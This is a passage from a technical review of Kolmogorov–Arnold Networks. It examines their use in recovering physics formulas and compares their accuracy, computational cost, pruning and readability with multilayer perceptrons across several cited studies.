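The training data came from simulation. For a state with amplitude $\psi_n$ at site $n$ of a chain of $N$ sites, the inverse participation ratio is

$$\text{IPR}=\frac{\sum_n|\psi_n|^4}{\left(\sum_n|\psi_n|^2\right)^2},$$

and the fractal dimension is $-\log(\text{IPR})/\log N$. A state spread evenly over all sites has an IPR of $1/N$ and a dimension of 1. A state on a single site has an IPR of 1 and a dimension of 0. The KAN learned to classify states as spread out or confined from their energy $E$ and the settings of the model. The boundary between the two classes is the mobility edge.

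In the simplest case, the mosaic model, Liu and colleagues supplied nearly all the structure themselves. They set the last edge function to a sigmoid, the usual S-shaped curve for classification, and made the dependence on the potential's strength $\lambda$ linear. The [2,1] network then had to learn only one curve, the mobility edge as a function of energy, and the result matched the theory well.

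For the generalized Aubry–André model (GAAM), theory gives

$$\alpha E+2\lambda-2=0,$$

where $\alpha$ controls the shape of the potential. A [4,2,1,1] KAN classified 98.7% of states correctly and ignored the potential's phase $\varphi$, as it should. Most of its curves looked straight or parabolic, so Liu and colleagues limited the operator library to linear and quadratic functions. The automatic mode then produced a longer equation. Any multiple of an equation describes the same boundary, so one can divide this one by its coefficient of $\alpha E$, 21.06, to compare it with the theory:

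$$\alpha E+2.14\lambda-2.59+(0.07E^2+0.03E+0.17\alpha^2+0.04\alpha)=0.$$

In the conference version, Liu and colleagues list the formula's accuracy as 99.0%, compared with 99.2% for the theory. They call the extra terms negligible and suggest that a user could delete them and round the coefficients to small integers.

The recovery is harder than this suggests. The constant would round to −3, not −2. The terms in brackets also matter. At $\alpha=0.5$ and $E=2$, the full equation puts the boundary at $\lambda=0.55$, close to the correct value of 0.5, but without these terms the boundary moves to 0.74. A user would therefore have to refit the coefficients after deleting the terms. High accuracy is a weak test of such a formula, because a small error in the boundary affects only the states close to it.

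### Trading accuracy for simplicity

The modified Aubry–André model (MAAM) was harder. Here electrons can hop between distant sites, and $p$ sets how quickly the hopping weakens with distance. The true edge is

$$\lambda\cosh p=E+e^p.$$

A [4,2,1,1] KAN reached only about 75% accuracy, while a [4,3,1,1] KAN reached 98.4%. Pruning then reduced the larger network to [4,2,1,1] with 97.7% accuracy. The smaller shape was therefore adequate, but training it from scratch had failed to find good curves.

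Liu and colleagues describe the rest through an imaginary physics student who sets more and more of the edge functions by hand:

| Stage | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Theory | 98.6% |
| Automatic mode on the [4,3,1,1] network | 97.1% |
| Pruning, then automatic mode | 97.7% |
| Some edges set to linear or quadratic, then automatic mode | 97.7% |
| Cosh for the edges from $p$ | 96.6% |
| Quadratics for the edges from $p$ | 95.4% |

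(Their text gives 96.9% for the version with cosh.) The automatic formulas are long combinations of sines, arctangents and exponentials. The last formula is a polynomial, which is much easier to read but less accurate. Liu and colleagues see this as an advantage because the user can choose from a family of formulas.

None of these formulas is the theoretical one, however. The version with cosh is

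$$\begin{aligned}6.92E&-6.23(-0.92\lambda-1)^2+2572.45\bigl(-0.05\lambda+0.95\cosh(0.11p+0.4)-1\bigr)^2\\&-12.96\cosh^2(0.53p+0.16)+19.89=0.\end{aligned}$$

The formula contains cosh because the user put it there, and it still has no simple product $\lambda\cosh p$. For $p=1$ and $\lambda=2$, the printed formula also gives an edge at about $E=7.1$, while the theoretical value is 0.37. It can hardly have classified 96.6% of states correctly in this form, so there is probably a misprint. Rounding to two decimals inside the bracket is also risky, because the bracket is squared and multiplied by 2,572.

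Liu and colleagues argue that the student would have done worse with ordinary symbolic regression. But they do not report trying it on these data, and the GAAM formula is short enough that a dedicated program might well find it. Elsewhere in the conference version, they concede that the KAN ranked second to last on GEOBENCH, a symbolic regression benchmark, and respond that benchmarks do not reward interaction with a user. That is a fair point, but the user's involvement makes it hard to tell how much of a successful result is due to the KAN.

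*Many-body mobility edges in one dimension* has since addressed interacting systems, which are harder to study because physicists still debate how localization works in them.

### Conserved quantities

*KAN 2.0* applies the method to several kinds of physical law. All its examples use known physics and simulated or computed data. The paper appeared in *Physical Review X* in 2025 as *Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks Meet Science*, according to the reference list of He and colleagues.

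A conserved quantity, such as energy, stays constant as a system moves. If the state $\mathbf z$ changes at the rate $\mathbf f(\mathbf z)$, then $H(\mathbf z)$ is conserved exactly when $\mathbf f\cdot\nabla H=0$ everywhere. *KAN 2.0* represents $H$ by a KAN and trains it to bring this product close to zero at random states. It first rescales the gradient to length 1, because a constant $H$ would otherwise satisfy the condition.

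The test system is a particle that moves on a spring in two dimensions, with position $(x,y)$ and momentum $(p_x,p_y)$. Three random seeds gave three different conserved quantities: the energy in the $x$ direction, $(x^2+p_x^2)/2$, the energy in the $y$ direction, and the angular momentum $xp_y-yp_x$.

These are the textbook answers, but any function of them is also conserved, so the condition alone does not determine these particular formulas. The network's shape probably helped produce them, because its hidden row had two multiplication nodes and no addition nodes, and each of the three quantities is a sum or difference of two products. The user has to supply $\mathbf f$, so the method derives consequences from known equations of motion rather than discovering a law from measurements.

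### A Lagrangian and a questionable choice

A Lagrangian $L$ is a function of position $q$ and velocity $v$ from which the equations of motion follow. In ordinary mechanics it is the kinetic energy minus the potential energy. *KAN 2.0* trains a KAN to represent $L$ so that the resulting accelerations match the data. Computing an acceleration requires dividing by $\partial^2L/\partial v^2$, which makes training unstable when that derivative is near zero. *KAN 2.0* avoids this by starting with a network that already contains the kinetic energy $v^2/2$, for which the derivative is 1.

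For a pendulum, the velocity part stayed quadratic and the position part became a cosine, as expected. For a relativistic particle in a uniform field, the method found the correct potential, $q$, but not a formula for the velocity part, which is a composite function, because the library contained only simple functions. A [1,1,1] KAN with its first edge function fixed to a quadratic was then fitted to the learned curve. The best candidates for the second edge included $x^{1/2}$ and $x^{-1/2}$, and $x^{1/2}$ fitted slightly better.

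*KAN 2.0* nevertheless treats $x^{-1/2}$ as correct. In units where the mass and the speed of light are 1, the kinetic energy is $1/\sqrt{1-v^2}-1$, which becomes infinite at the speed of light. The paper presents this as an example of prior knowledge correcting an imperfect fit.

In textbook mechanics, the velocity part of a relativistic Lagrangian is $-\sqrt{1-v^2}$, not the kinetic energy. Its derivative with respect to $v$ is $v/\sqrt{1-v^2}$, the correct relativistic momentum, whereas the derivative of $1/\sqrt{1-v^2}$ is $v/(1-v^2)^{3/2}$, which is not. If the simulated accelerations followed the standard equation of motion, the square root was correct and the user, relying on prior knowledge, replaced it with a wrong formula. A human can improve a formula by steering the choice, but here it would have been safer to check the accelerations predicted by both candidates.

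### A hidden symmetry

Karl Schwarzschild's description of a black hole makes the space around it look curved. Seventeen years later, physicists showed that a shift of the time coordinate makes each slice of space flat. The shift $\Delta t$ depends only on the distance $r$ from the centre. *KAN 2.0* assumes the other coordinates are unchanged and trains a KAN to find $\Delta t(r)$. This KAN has one input and one output, so it is a single spline.

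An MLP reached a loss of $10^{-8}$, but the KAN stalled at $10^{-3}$. The KAN's curve followed the correct solution up to some point and then switched to its negative. Both signs are valid because the geometry of each slice depends only on the square of the slope of $\Delta t$, so the error comes from the switch between them. About one in three random seeds gave a smooth curve.

The paper then trained the KAN to copy the MLP's smooth solution and refined its grid to 1,000 intervals, which reduced the loss to $10^{-15}$. This shows that splines can fit a curve with impressive precision. But an MLP had to find the right curve first, and the result is a numerical curve rather than a formula.

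### Material laws and harmful hints

The last set of experiments in *KAN 2.0* concerns a rubber-like material. Nine numbers $F_{ij}$ describe how it deforms, and the network has to predict the resulting stresses. For small deformations, the stresses follow a simple linear law. The exact laws used to generate the data include

$$P_{11}=\mu(F_{11}^2+F_{12}^2+F_{13}^2-1)+\lambda\log|F|,$$

$$P_{12}=\mu(F_{11}F_{21}+F_{12}F_{22}+F_{13}F_{23}),$$

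where $|F|$ is the determinant of the nine numbers and $\mu$ and $\lambda$ now measure stiffness, with values of about 0.42 and 0.28.

The search for $P_{11}$ started from a KAN that contained the linear law, with a loss of $10^{-2}$. Training lowered the loss only to $6\times10^{-3}$. Adding the determinant as an input, on the assumption that it mattered, lowered the loss to $2\times10^{-4}$. Symbolification then gave the correct formula, with a loss of $3\times10^{-11}$.

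Adding the determinant as an input was a very strong hint. The determinant is a sum of six products of three numbers each, which the network would otherwise have had to construct. A materials engineer might reasonably think to add it, since it measures the change in volume, but someone without that background probably would not.

For $P_{12}$, starting from the linear law $\mu(F_{12}+F_{21})$ as a hint gave a worse result than starting from random values. Training made only small corrections to the linear law, and the final loss was $7\times10^{-3}$. Starting from random values, with penalties and pruning, the procedure recovered the exact form with a loss of $6\times10^{-9}$.

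The linear law is a close approximation here because the data stayed near an undeformed material, where $F_{11}$, $F_{22}$ and $F_{33}$ are near 1 and the other six numbers are near 0. The sum $F_{11}F_{21}+F_{12}F_{22}$ is then almost $F_{21}+F_{12}$. The linear law omits only products of two small numbers, each at most 0.2, so no omitted term exceeds 0.04. *KAN 2.0* suggests that the linear law lies near a poor local minimum, a point from which small changes do not help. It cautions against expecting the same on larger problems, where a rough starting solution may be better than none. It also says that the recovered formulas are not its main result, because prior knowledge influenced the process. It claims instead that the software makes guesses easy to test, and these examples support that claim.

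### Getting some of the structure from data

*KAN 2.0* also describes a method meant to reduce the need for guesses. If a function $f$ is a sum $g(x_1)+h(x_2)$, its mixed second derivative $\partial^2f/\partial x_1\partial x_2$ is zero everywhere. If $f$ is a product $g(x_1)h(x_2)$, the same holds for $\log|f|$. The software computes these derivatives from a trained network and uses them to group the inputs.

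For the formula $qvB/m$, a large KAN first showed that the four variables contribute separate factors. The user could then build a second KAN with a separate branch for each variable, train it and match its edge functions to symbolic ones. Because the hint about the structure came from the data, it is more useful for discovery than a hint from someone who knows the answer.

According to the paper, however, the tests' results can change with the random seed or the threshold for treating a derivative as zero. A network can also fit the data closely and still have very inaccurate second derivatives. For example, adding $0.001\sin(1000x)$ to a function changes its value by at most 0.001 but its second derivative by up to 1,000. The tests do not require a KAN. Trained MLPs also gave the correct groupings on the paper's two examples.

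In some sciences, this grouping may be the most a user can expect. *KAN 2.0* argues that systems in chemistry and biology are often too complex for a short formula, but that knowing which variables matter and which act together can still be valuable. A pruned KAN could therefore be useful even when symbolification fails.

### Later applications

Work on light in patterned materials is closer to an open research problem. *Interpretable Artificial Intelligence for Topological Photonics*, by Ghorashi, Vaidya and colleagues, uses KANs to predict the band symmetries of two-dimensional photonic crystals, materials whose repeating structure controls which light waves can pass. Some of these symmetries lead to light modes that survive imperfections in the material. Designers want to choose the symmetry first and then find a crystal that has it. This is hard because the structure can vary continuously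 while the symmetry takes only discrete values.

Ghorashi and colleagues also use KANs for this inverse design problem. Inverse design is well suited to testing on fresh data, because a physicist can simulate each proposed crystal and check whether it has the intended symmetry. Three members of the team, Vaidya, Liu and Tegmark, also co-wrote *KAN*, so the team is not independent of the original work.

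He and colleagues had much less room for such a test in their work on particle masses, where the target was already a known formula. In their set of four average masses, the isospin $I$ fixes the hypercharge, so the formula reduces to a quadratic in $I$. Setting its three free constants takes three of the masses, which leaves one as a check.

Ruhle (2025), in *Structure-Induced Interpretability in Kolmogorov–Arnold Networks*, proposes using language models and image models to suggest candidate functions for a particular science. He illustrates the interpretability of KANs with an example from representation theory, the branch of mathematics that describes symmetries by matrices. Candidates from the right field could prevent formulas like D, in which functions from a general library matched each curve closely but obscured the relation.

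## Accuracy, cost and readability on larger problems

The networks in the scientific examples were small. The [17,1,14] network for knots has 31 edges, few enough to look at one by one. Networks for images, text and sensor readings usually need thousands of edges. A KAN edge takes much more computation than an MLP connection, so on such problems a KAN should either predict better than an MLP or remain readable.

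### The cost of one edge

Yu, Yu and Wang (2024), in *KAN or MLP*, give formulas for the cost of a layer with $d_{in}$ inputs and $d_{out}$ outputs. With splines of degree $K$ on $G$ intervals, the numbers of parameters are

$$P_{\text{KAN}}=d_{in}d_{out}(G+K+3)+d_{out},\qquad P_{\text{MLP}}=d_{in}d_{out}+d_{out}.$$

The numbers of FLOPs, the arithmetic operations needed for one prediction, are

$$F_{\text{KAN}}=d_{in}d_{out}\left[9K(G+1.5K)+2G-2.5K+3\right]+c\,d_{in},$$

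$$F_{\text{MLP}}=2d_{in}d_{out}+c\,d_{out},$$

where $c$ is the cost of the fixed nonlinear function. With cubic splines and five intervals, an edge has 11 parameters and takes 262 FLOPs. An MLP connection has one parameter and takes two FLOPs, a multiplication and an addition. Almost all of the 262 come from the term $9K(G+1.5K)$, the cost of building the spline's bumps. The official software builds cubic bumps from quadratic ones, quadratic from linear and linear from constant, and the formula charges every edge for this work.

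A network of shape [784,64,10], which could sort images of 28 by 28 pixels into ten classes, has 50,816 connections:

| | Parameters | FLOPs |
|---|---|---|
| KAN | 559,050 | 13.3 million |
| MLP | 50,890 | 0.1 million |

Papers count parameters differently. *PowerMLP* (Qiu, Miao and colleagues, 2024) counts $G+K+2$ per edge, which is ten here (eight spline coefficients and two scales). Whether networks are compared by parameters or by FLOPs matters far more than how the parameters are counted. A KAN needs about 24 FLOPs per parameter and an MLP about two, so a KAN with the same number of parameters as an MLP does about twelve times as much arithmetic.

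### Equal parameters and equal FLOPs

Yu and colleagues ran the first broad comparison of KANs and MLPs with either the parameter count or the number of floating-point operations (FLOPs) held equal. They trained networks with one or two hidden layers on 20 classification datasets, varied the widths and grids, and compared the best accuracy at each budget. Keeping the budgets equal made the KANs much narrower, with 2 to 16 nodes per hidden layer compared with 32 to 1,024 in the MLPs.

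MLPs did better on six of the eight general machine-learning datasets, all eight image datasets, both audio datasets and one of the two text datasets. On the other text dataset, KANs seemed to lead at equal parameters and MLPs at equal FLOPs. Hou, Ji and colleagues (2024), in *Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks*, a critical review that they revised in September 2025, tabulate the averages:

| Area | Datasets | KAN | MLP |
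|---|---|---|---|
| General machine learning | 8 | 85.96% | 86.16% |
| Images | 8 | 77.88% | 85.88% |
| Text | 2 | 79.95% | 80.45% |
| Audio | 2 | 15.49% | 17.74% |
| Formula fitting (RMSE) | 8 | 0.0012 | 0.0074 |

Only the gap for images is large. On audio both kinds of network did so badly that the difference hardly matters.

For formula fitting, Yu and colleagues used eight functions from Liu and colleagues' tests. At equal parameters, KANs had the lower error on seven of the eight. At equal FLOPs, they had the lower error on two, the higher error on one and roughly the same error on the other five. The equal-parameter comparison may be the relevant one for a scientist with a small problem, since even an inefficient network of that size runs quickly. Both comparisons measure only prediction error, not recovery of the formula.

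In every task, the score was the best test result a network reached at any point in training. This makes all the results look somewhat too good, but it probably doesn't favour one side much. Repeating some of the comparisons with a different optimiser gave similar results.

### Splines on the nodes

Yu and colleagues then asked why KANs did well on formulas. They kept the MLP's ordinary weights but replaced its fixed nonlinear function with a learned B-spline. This MLP matched or beat the KAN on all eight formula-fitting tasks. It also reached about the KAN's accuracy on two general datasets where the KAN had matched or beaten the original MLP, but splines barely helped on images.

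So the advantage in accuracy seems to come from having learned curves at all, not from having a separate one on every edge. This matters for extraction too, because an MLP with splines on its nodes can represent the running example, $\exp(\sin(\pi x)+y^2)$, with three learned curves, the same number as in the pruned KAN. One node can receive only $x$ and learn the sine, another can receive only $y$ and learn the square, and a third can add the two and learn the exponential. Yu and colleagues did not prune their networks, so they did not test whether training would produce those three curves.

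### What the critical review adds

In their review, Hou and colleagues conclude that KANs beat MLPs only on symbolic problems, and that the computing overhead of KANs ranges from 1.36 to 100 times. The review's conclusions are often harsher than the evidence it collects. Its main accuracy comparison comes from Yu and colleagues, not from new experiments. The overhead range comes from other papers with different tasks and implementations, so it isn't a confidence interval for any particular network.

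Some of its tables are hard to trace. One breaks down the advantage of KANs on formulas by five classes of function, from polynomials to composites, and gives its source only as "multiple symbolic regression benchmarks". The KANs' error is lower by a factor of 6.0 to 6.7 in every class, which is remarkably uniform. The bottom row gives average errors of 0.0012 and 0.0074, but the five rows above it average to 0.00094 and 0.0059. The printed averages match those from Yu and colleagues' eight functions, so it would be unwise to count this table as independent confirmation.

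The review offers two explanations of its own. It argues that splines suit formulas because most formulas are smooth, which is plausible. It also argues that splines suit images badly because images contain sharp edges, which is less convincing. The splines in the first layer of a KAN are functions of one pixel's brightness, not of position in the picture, so a sharp boundary between a dark and a bright region doesn't require a sharp curve on any edge of the network. A more likely problem is that one pixel's brightness is weak evidence of what the picture shows, so a flexible curve for each pixel helps less than a wider hidden layer would.

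The review also says that the number of spline parameters grows exponentially with the number of inputs. This contradicts its own formula for a KAN layer, which is linear in the number of inputs.

### Twelve tabular datasets

*Is the Statistical Advantage Worth the Cost?* (Toledo, Jacinto and colleagues, July 2026) reports a more favourable result for KANs. The researchers trained both kinds of network five times on each of twelve tabular datasets, with fixed settings and no tuning. The KANs had the higher average accuracy on nine datasets and the higher F1 score, which balances false alarms against misses, on ten.

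| Task (three datasets each) | Accuracy of KAN minus MLP | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Two classes | +2.9 points | 0.001 |
| Several classes | +3.9 points (median) | 0.001 |
| Several labels at once | −1.4 points | 0.066 |
| Ordered classes | +1.2 points | 0.111 |
| All twelve datasets | +1.8 points | 0.001 |

The last p-value is too low for judging how KANs would do on a new dataset. The reported effect size and p-value are consistent with a test on 60 pairs, one per run. But the five runs on each dataset share its peculiarities, so they are not independent evidence about datasets in general. A paired t-test on the twelve published averages gives a p-value of about 0.08. The advantage may well be real, but the results on twelve datasets are not enough to establish it.

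The KANs were also much larger than the MLPs. On nine datasets, the KAN and the MLP both had two hidden rows of 16 nodes, but by the published counts the KAN had about 16 times as many parameters. These counts equal 16 numbers per edge, plus 12 for each node that feeds a layer and 4 for each node that receives a layer's output. Twelve is also the number of grid points that a cubic spline on five intervals uses, including those beyond the ends of its range, so the counts apparently include stored numbers that training does not adjust. If only coefficients and scales are counted, the KANs were nine to ten times as large as the MLPs. On the three datasets with several labels, the KANs were half as wide as the MLPs but still had four to five times as many parameters.

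The differences in running time were larger still. The MLPs all trained in about three seconds or less, while the KANs took from 30 seconds to almost two hours. On every dataset, the KAN took at least about 50 times as long as the MLP. On a dataset of emails, the KAN took 7,101 seconds, compared with 3.1 for the MLP, and was less accurate.

Toledo and colleagues suggest KANs where precision matters most and MLPs where resources are limited. But in the time it takes to train a KAN, someone could train dozens of MLPs with different widths and learning rates and keep the one that does best on validation data. The untuned MLPs may also have stopped training while they were still improving, since both networks made the same number of passes through the data and the KANs levelled off sooner on most datasets. Only the MLPs used dropout, which switches off a random fifth of the nodes at each training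 step and could hurt a layer of only 16 nodes. Toledo and colleagues set out to compare the two networks at default settings, and their results do that fairly.

### Faster code and the loss of pruning tools

In their original paper, Liu and colleagues called slow training the biggest bottleneck of KANs and said that KANs train about ten times slower than MLPs with the same number of parameters. Defenders of KANs can fairly blame some of this on the software. Efficient KAN, an independent implementation, calculates the heights of the bumps once for each input node and combines them by matrix multiplication, which graphics processors do well. With five intervals, each edge then needs only about eight multiplications and additions for its spline, so the figure of 262 FLOPs overstates the computation required.

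Barašin, Bertalanič and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks for Interpretable Time Series Classification*, compared the implementations on 117 datasets. These are averages over the datasets for networks with two hidden rows of 40 nodes (KAN) and three of 300 (MLP):

| Network | F1 score | Parameters | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official KAN | 0.30 | 257,649 | 45 s |
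| Efficient KAN | 0.70 | 257,649 | 91 s |
| MLP | 0.64 | 344,518 | 110 s |

Both KANs have the same shape and the same kind of splines, so they can represent the same functions, and the difference between 0.30 and 0.70 must come from how they train. The official version penalises the outputs of edge functions, while Efficient KAN penalises their coefficients, and the two responded in opposite ways to the learning rate. A poor result may therefore reflect one program with one setting rather than KANs in general. The MLP's result may also reflect its settings, since it trained with a very strong penalty on its weights. The MLP was also the slowest here, which is odd because it was by far the fastest in most other studies.

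Efficient KAN also did better at continual learning, where a network must learn tasks one after another without forgetting the earlier ones. Yu and colleagues taught networks to recognise handwritten digits in three groups. After the third group, their KANs got every digit from the first two groups wrong, while an MLP of the same size (0.4 million parameters) still recognised 74% of the first group and 65% of the second. *A Preliminary Study on Continual Learning in Computer Vision Using Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (Cacciatore, Morelli and colleagues, 2024) also compared networks with equal numbers of parameters on handwritten digits, but found that Efficient KAN beat both the MLP and the official KAN.

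Formulas are harder to extract from Efficient KAN, the faster version that scored 0.70 on time series. It saves memory by not storing the output of each edge, but the official software needs those outputs to prune a network and to match its curves to named functions. Cacciatore and colleagues point out that Efficient KAN does not directly support either step. A programmer could fill this gap in the tools, because every curve can be rebuilt from its coefficients.

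### PowerMLP

Qiu and colleagues go further and replace the KAN by an MLP that can represent the same functions. They use the fact that a spline bump is a sum of simple powers. Write $u_+$ for $u$ when $u$ is positive and 0 otherwise. A cubic bump on a grid with spacing 1 is

$$B(x)=\tfrac16\left[x_+^3-4(x-1)_+^3+6(x-2)_+^3-4(x-3)_+^3+(x-4)_+^3\right].$$

At $x=2$ this gives $(8-4)/6=4/6$, the height at the middle of a bump. A node that cubes the positive part of a weighted sum can compute each of these terms without building up from simpler bumps. PowerMLP consists of such nodes, plus a term that works like the SiLU term in a KAN.

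In eight timing tests with matched numbers of parameters, PowerMLP trained about 40 times faster than the official KAN and nearly as fast as an ordinary MLP. It also had the lowest error on 11 of 15 special functions with about 25 parameters, and on 10 of 15 with about 700. These results only partly support the claim that KANs are good at formulas, since the ordinary MLP beat the KAN on 11 of the functions at the smaller size and lost to it on 10 at the larger size. The small KAN had the shape [2,1,1], which is ideal for a function like $\exp(\sin(\pi x)+y^2)$ but too restrictive for most functions of two variables.

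On the knot data, a PowerMLP with the three important invariants reached 86.7% accuracy, higher than any of the formulas for the signature, but it did not produce a formula. Qiu and colleagues prove that PowerMLPs and KANs represent exactly the same functions on any bounded range, but the PowerMLP is harder to read. Their conversion turns a KAN of width $w$ into a PowerMLP of width up to $w^2(G+K)$, so a KAN with five nodes per row and five-interval cubic splines could need a width of 200. It also splits each curve into several cubed terms, and a reader could not recognise a sine from any one of them.

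### Language models

Language models use large MLPs between their attention layers, so they are a natural place to try KANs. *Kolmogorov–Arnold Networks for Small Language Models* (2026) tried them in models with about 10 to 14 million parameters. On a small corpus of simple dialogues, the B-spline version had 15% fewer parameters than the MLP version but a higher loss (0.288 against 0.277), and it took twice as long to train and to generate text.

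Two other variants performed about as well as the MLP. They use Chebyshev polynomials or ratios of polynomials instead of splines, and they share a few learned functions among groups of nodes. On a benchmark of grammatical sentence pairs, these variants and two kinds of MLP all scored between 62.4% and 63.1% on average over ten seeds, while the B-spline KAN scored about 59%. Both variants connect their nodes by ordinary weights, so they are more like the MLPs with learned curves in Yu and colleagues' test than like a KAN with a curve on every edge.

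FLOP counts were a poor guide to speed. The Chebyshev version of a layer needs 0.7% more FLOPs than the MLP version, but it ran 9.2 times slower on a laptop and 5.5 times slower on an Nvidia graphics card. Most of the time went into evaluating the polynomials, which involves many small steps that use the hardware inefficiently.

### How many edges can go

If a KAN is slower and no more accurate, readability is the remaining reason to use it. Removing 95% of the edges of the [784,64,10] network would leave about 2,541 curves. Looking at each one for ten seconds would take a person seven hours. Pruning would have to remove 99.94% of the edges to leave 30 curves.

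*SHARe-KAN* (2025) tests pruning on a network that locates objects in photographs, with a KAN on top of a standard image network. Before pruning, its mean average precision, the usual score for this task, was 82.25%. At a target sparsity of only about 10%, the score fell to 75.34% with one seed and to 29.90% with another. Further training brought every run back to within half a point of the original, so the network could do without the removed edges once it had adjusted. This retraining took about as much computing as training the network in the first place.

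The language model tolerated more pruning. *Kolmogorov–Arnold Networks for Small Language Models* ranks all 884,736 edges by their activity and removes the least active ones without retraining. Removing 20 to 25% raised the loss by less than 0.005, and removing half raised it from about 0.29 to 0.355. Removing a random half raised it to 1.87, so the ranking clearly finds edges that matter less. An MLP did almost as well when it lost the same fraction of its hidden nodes. At 40%, its loss rose by 0.029, compared with 0.021 for the KAN. This is a good result for efficiency, but it doesn't make the network easier to read, because 442,368 curves remain after removing half.

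Results on tabular data are more promising. On concrete-strength data, *Softly Symbolifying Kolmogorov–Arnold Networks* reports a median of 61 active edges out of 448, few enough for a patient person to study.

### How many edges have names

The language-model study also tried to fit the 50 most active edges in each of the six layers, matching each edge with one of six simple functions, including a cubic polynomial, a sigmoid and a tanh. The table gives the share of edges that at least one of these functions fit with an $R^2$ above 0.99.

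| Grid size | Validation loss | Edges matched |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.288 | 97% |
| 5 | 0.312 | 18.7% |
| 10 | 0.371 | 13.3% |
| 20 | 3.02 | 1% |

Most of the high match rate in the first row follows from the grid. A cubic spline on two intervals has five adjustable coefficients. Four are enough for any cubic polynomial, and the fifth only lets the curve bend differently on the two sides of the middle grid point. With the SiLU term, an edge function has six degrees of freedom, and fitting a cubic accounts for four of them, so cubics were unsurprisingly the most common match. Even in an untrained network with random coefficients, about 63% of the most active edges had a match. Training raised the share to between 93% and 97%, so it did make the curves simpler, though much less than those percentages alone suggest.

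*Kolmogorov–Arnold Networks for Small Language Models* attributes the fall at larger grids to the extra flexibility, because the first three losses are comparable. That is probably the main cause, but losses of 0.288 and 0.371 differ by 0.083, in a test where all the architectures differed by only about 0.011, so poorer training may explain part of the fall. In any case, each test covered only 300 edges, about one in 3,000, and these were the most active ones, which may not be typical.

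*In-Context Symbolic Regression for Robustness-Improved Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2026) points out that different functions may fit the same edge almost equally well, so a match is also weak evidence for the particular function chosen. The paper on language models describes its fits only as approximations on the observed range and does not claim to have found symbolic laws.

### Readable edges in an unreadable network

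Even if every surviving edge had a clear name, the whole network could still be impossible to understand. Each step of an ordinary MLP's calculation is easy to understand, but people still find MLPs hard to read because there are so many steps and each one works on a mixture of earlier results.

A large KAN has the same problem. If pruning removes 95% of the edges evenly from each layer of the [784,64,10] network, a hidden node still adds up about 39 functions of different pixels. Even if the next edge applies a perfect sine to that sum, a reader would not know what quantity the network is taking the sine of, because a sum of 39 pixel functions usually has no name or meaning. In the small formulas from physics, the intermediate sums often meant something, such as the combined rapidity in the velocity example.

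Depth makes this worse, because writing out the formula repeats the inner functions. Barašin and colleagues demonstrate readability on time series with 15 measurements, using a [15,15,15,3] network that has 495 edges before pruning. Each class score is a sum of 15 functions, each applied to a sum of 15 functions, each applied to a sum of 15 functions of the inputs. Written out in full, the formula contains $15\times15\times15=3{,}375$ innermost terms, although the first layer has only 225 different curves. They chose one of their smallest problems so that a plot would be legible, and say that the methods work equally well on all 117 datasets. However, the average series has 537 measurements, and their standard network for that length has about 23,400 edges.

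Small fitting errors can also become large relative to a node's output when the edges are summed. Suppose two edges into a node each have a standard deviation of 1 and are matched with an $R^2$ of 0.99, which leaves an error with a standard deviation of 0.1 on each. Suppose the edges also nearly cancel, so that their sum has a standard deviation of only 0.2. If the two errors are independent, they combine to about 0.14, or 70% of the sum's standard deviation. The formula would then be badly wrong at that node, even though both curves passed the test for a good match.

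At this scale, users mostly fall back on the simpler question of which inputs matter. Barašin and colleagues check the importance their KAN assigns to inputs against SHAP, a standard method based on Shapley values that scores how much each input contributes to a prediction. They report that the results support the KAN's interpretability. The scores are useful information about the data, but SHAP works on any model, and they also applied it to the MLP.

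## Comparison with equally sparse multilayer perceptrons

A pruned KAN has few connections, each with a learned curve. An ordinary trained MLP has many connections and no learned curves, so if the KAN is easier to read, either difference could be the reason. Separating the two explanations requires dense and pruned versions of both networks, but published comparisons usually omit the pruned MLP.

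On the 27 Feynman equations, Liu and colleagues tested KANs with and without pruning, but only unpruned MLPs. This hardly matters for accuracy, since pruning made little difference to the KANs' errors overall, but it matters more for readability because nobody had tried to make the MLPs readable. Similarly, the knot study compared a KAN with 31 edges to an MLP with 300 nodes in each hidden layer, too many for anyone to read.

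### What one edge is worth

It may seem fair to give both networks the same number of connections, but a KAN edge can do far more than an MLP connection. Consider an MLP whose nodes apply ReLU, a function that returns its input if the input is positive and zero otherwise. *A Practitioner's Guide to Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2025) writes an edge function as a small network of such nodes:

$$\varphi(x)=a_0+a_1x+\sum_j\alpha_j\,\text{ReLU}(x-b_j).$$

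This is a chain of straight lines. Each node adds one bend, at $b_j$, where the slope changes by $\alpha_j$.

Suppose the chain must stay within 0.01 of $\sin(\pi x)$ for $x$ between −1 and 1, and meets the curve at the ends of every piece. A straight line across a piece of length $h$ differs from the curve by at most $h^2/8$ times the largest second derivative, which is $\pi^2$ here. So $h$ can be at most about 0.090, and the chain needs 23 equal pieces. With 22, the error at the peak is 0.0102.

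Twenty-three pieces have 22 bends, so the MLP needs 22 nodes for the bends and one more for the straight-line term. Each node has one incoming and one outgoing connection, which makes 46 connections. A KAN needs a single edge, whose cubic spline can reach the same accuracy with five intervals and eight coefficients.

The ratio of 46 to 1 depends on how the pieces are placed, the permitted error and the function being represented. Using shorter pieces where the sine bends most reduces their number to about 17, and also letting the lines pass slightly above and below the curve reduces it to roughly a dozen. An error of 0.0001, however, would require 223 equal pieces, while a cubic spline would need only about three times as many intervals as before. For a straight line, an MLP connection can replace a KAN edge with about a tenth of the parameters.

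The running example, $\exp(\sin(\pi x)+y^2)$, shows how much the unit of comparison matters. Approximating each curve to within 0.01 with linear pieces of equal width takes 10 pieces for the square and 29 for the exponential.

| Network | Active connections | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| [2,1,1] KAN with named functions | 3 | 12 |
| [2,1,1] KAN with five-interval cubic splines | 3 | 30 |
| [2,33,1,29,1] ReLU MLP | 124 | 188 |

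The MLP's first hidden layer approximates the sine and the square, the single node in the middle adds them without applying ReLU, and the last hidden layer approximates the exponential. The KAN has far fewer connections and parameters, but by Yu and colleagues' formula, its three spline edges take 786 FLOPs, while the MLP's 124 connections take about 250.

The number of connections also depends on the layout. Without the single node in the middle, each of the 29 nodes in the last hidden layer would have to compute the sum separately from all 33 nodes in the first. The network would then need 957 connections instead of 62 to compute the same function.

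### Converting between KANs and MLPs

In *On the expressiveness and spectral bias of KANs*, Wang, Siegel and colleagues (2024) prove two general results for converting between KANs and MLPs whose nodes apply ReLU or a power of it, such as its cube.

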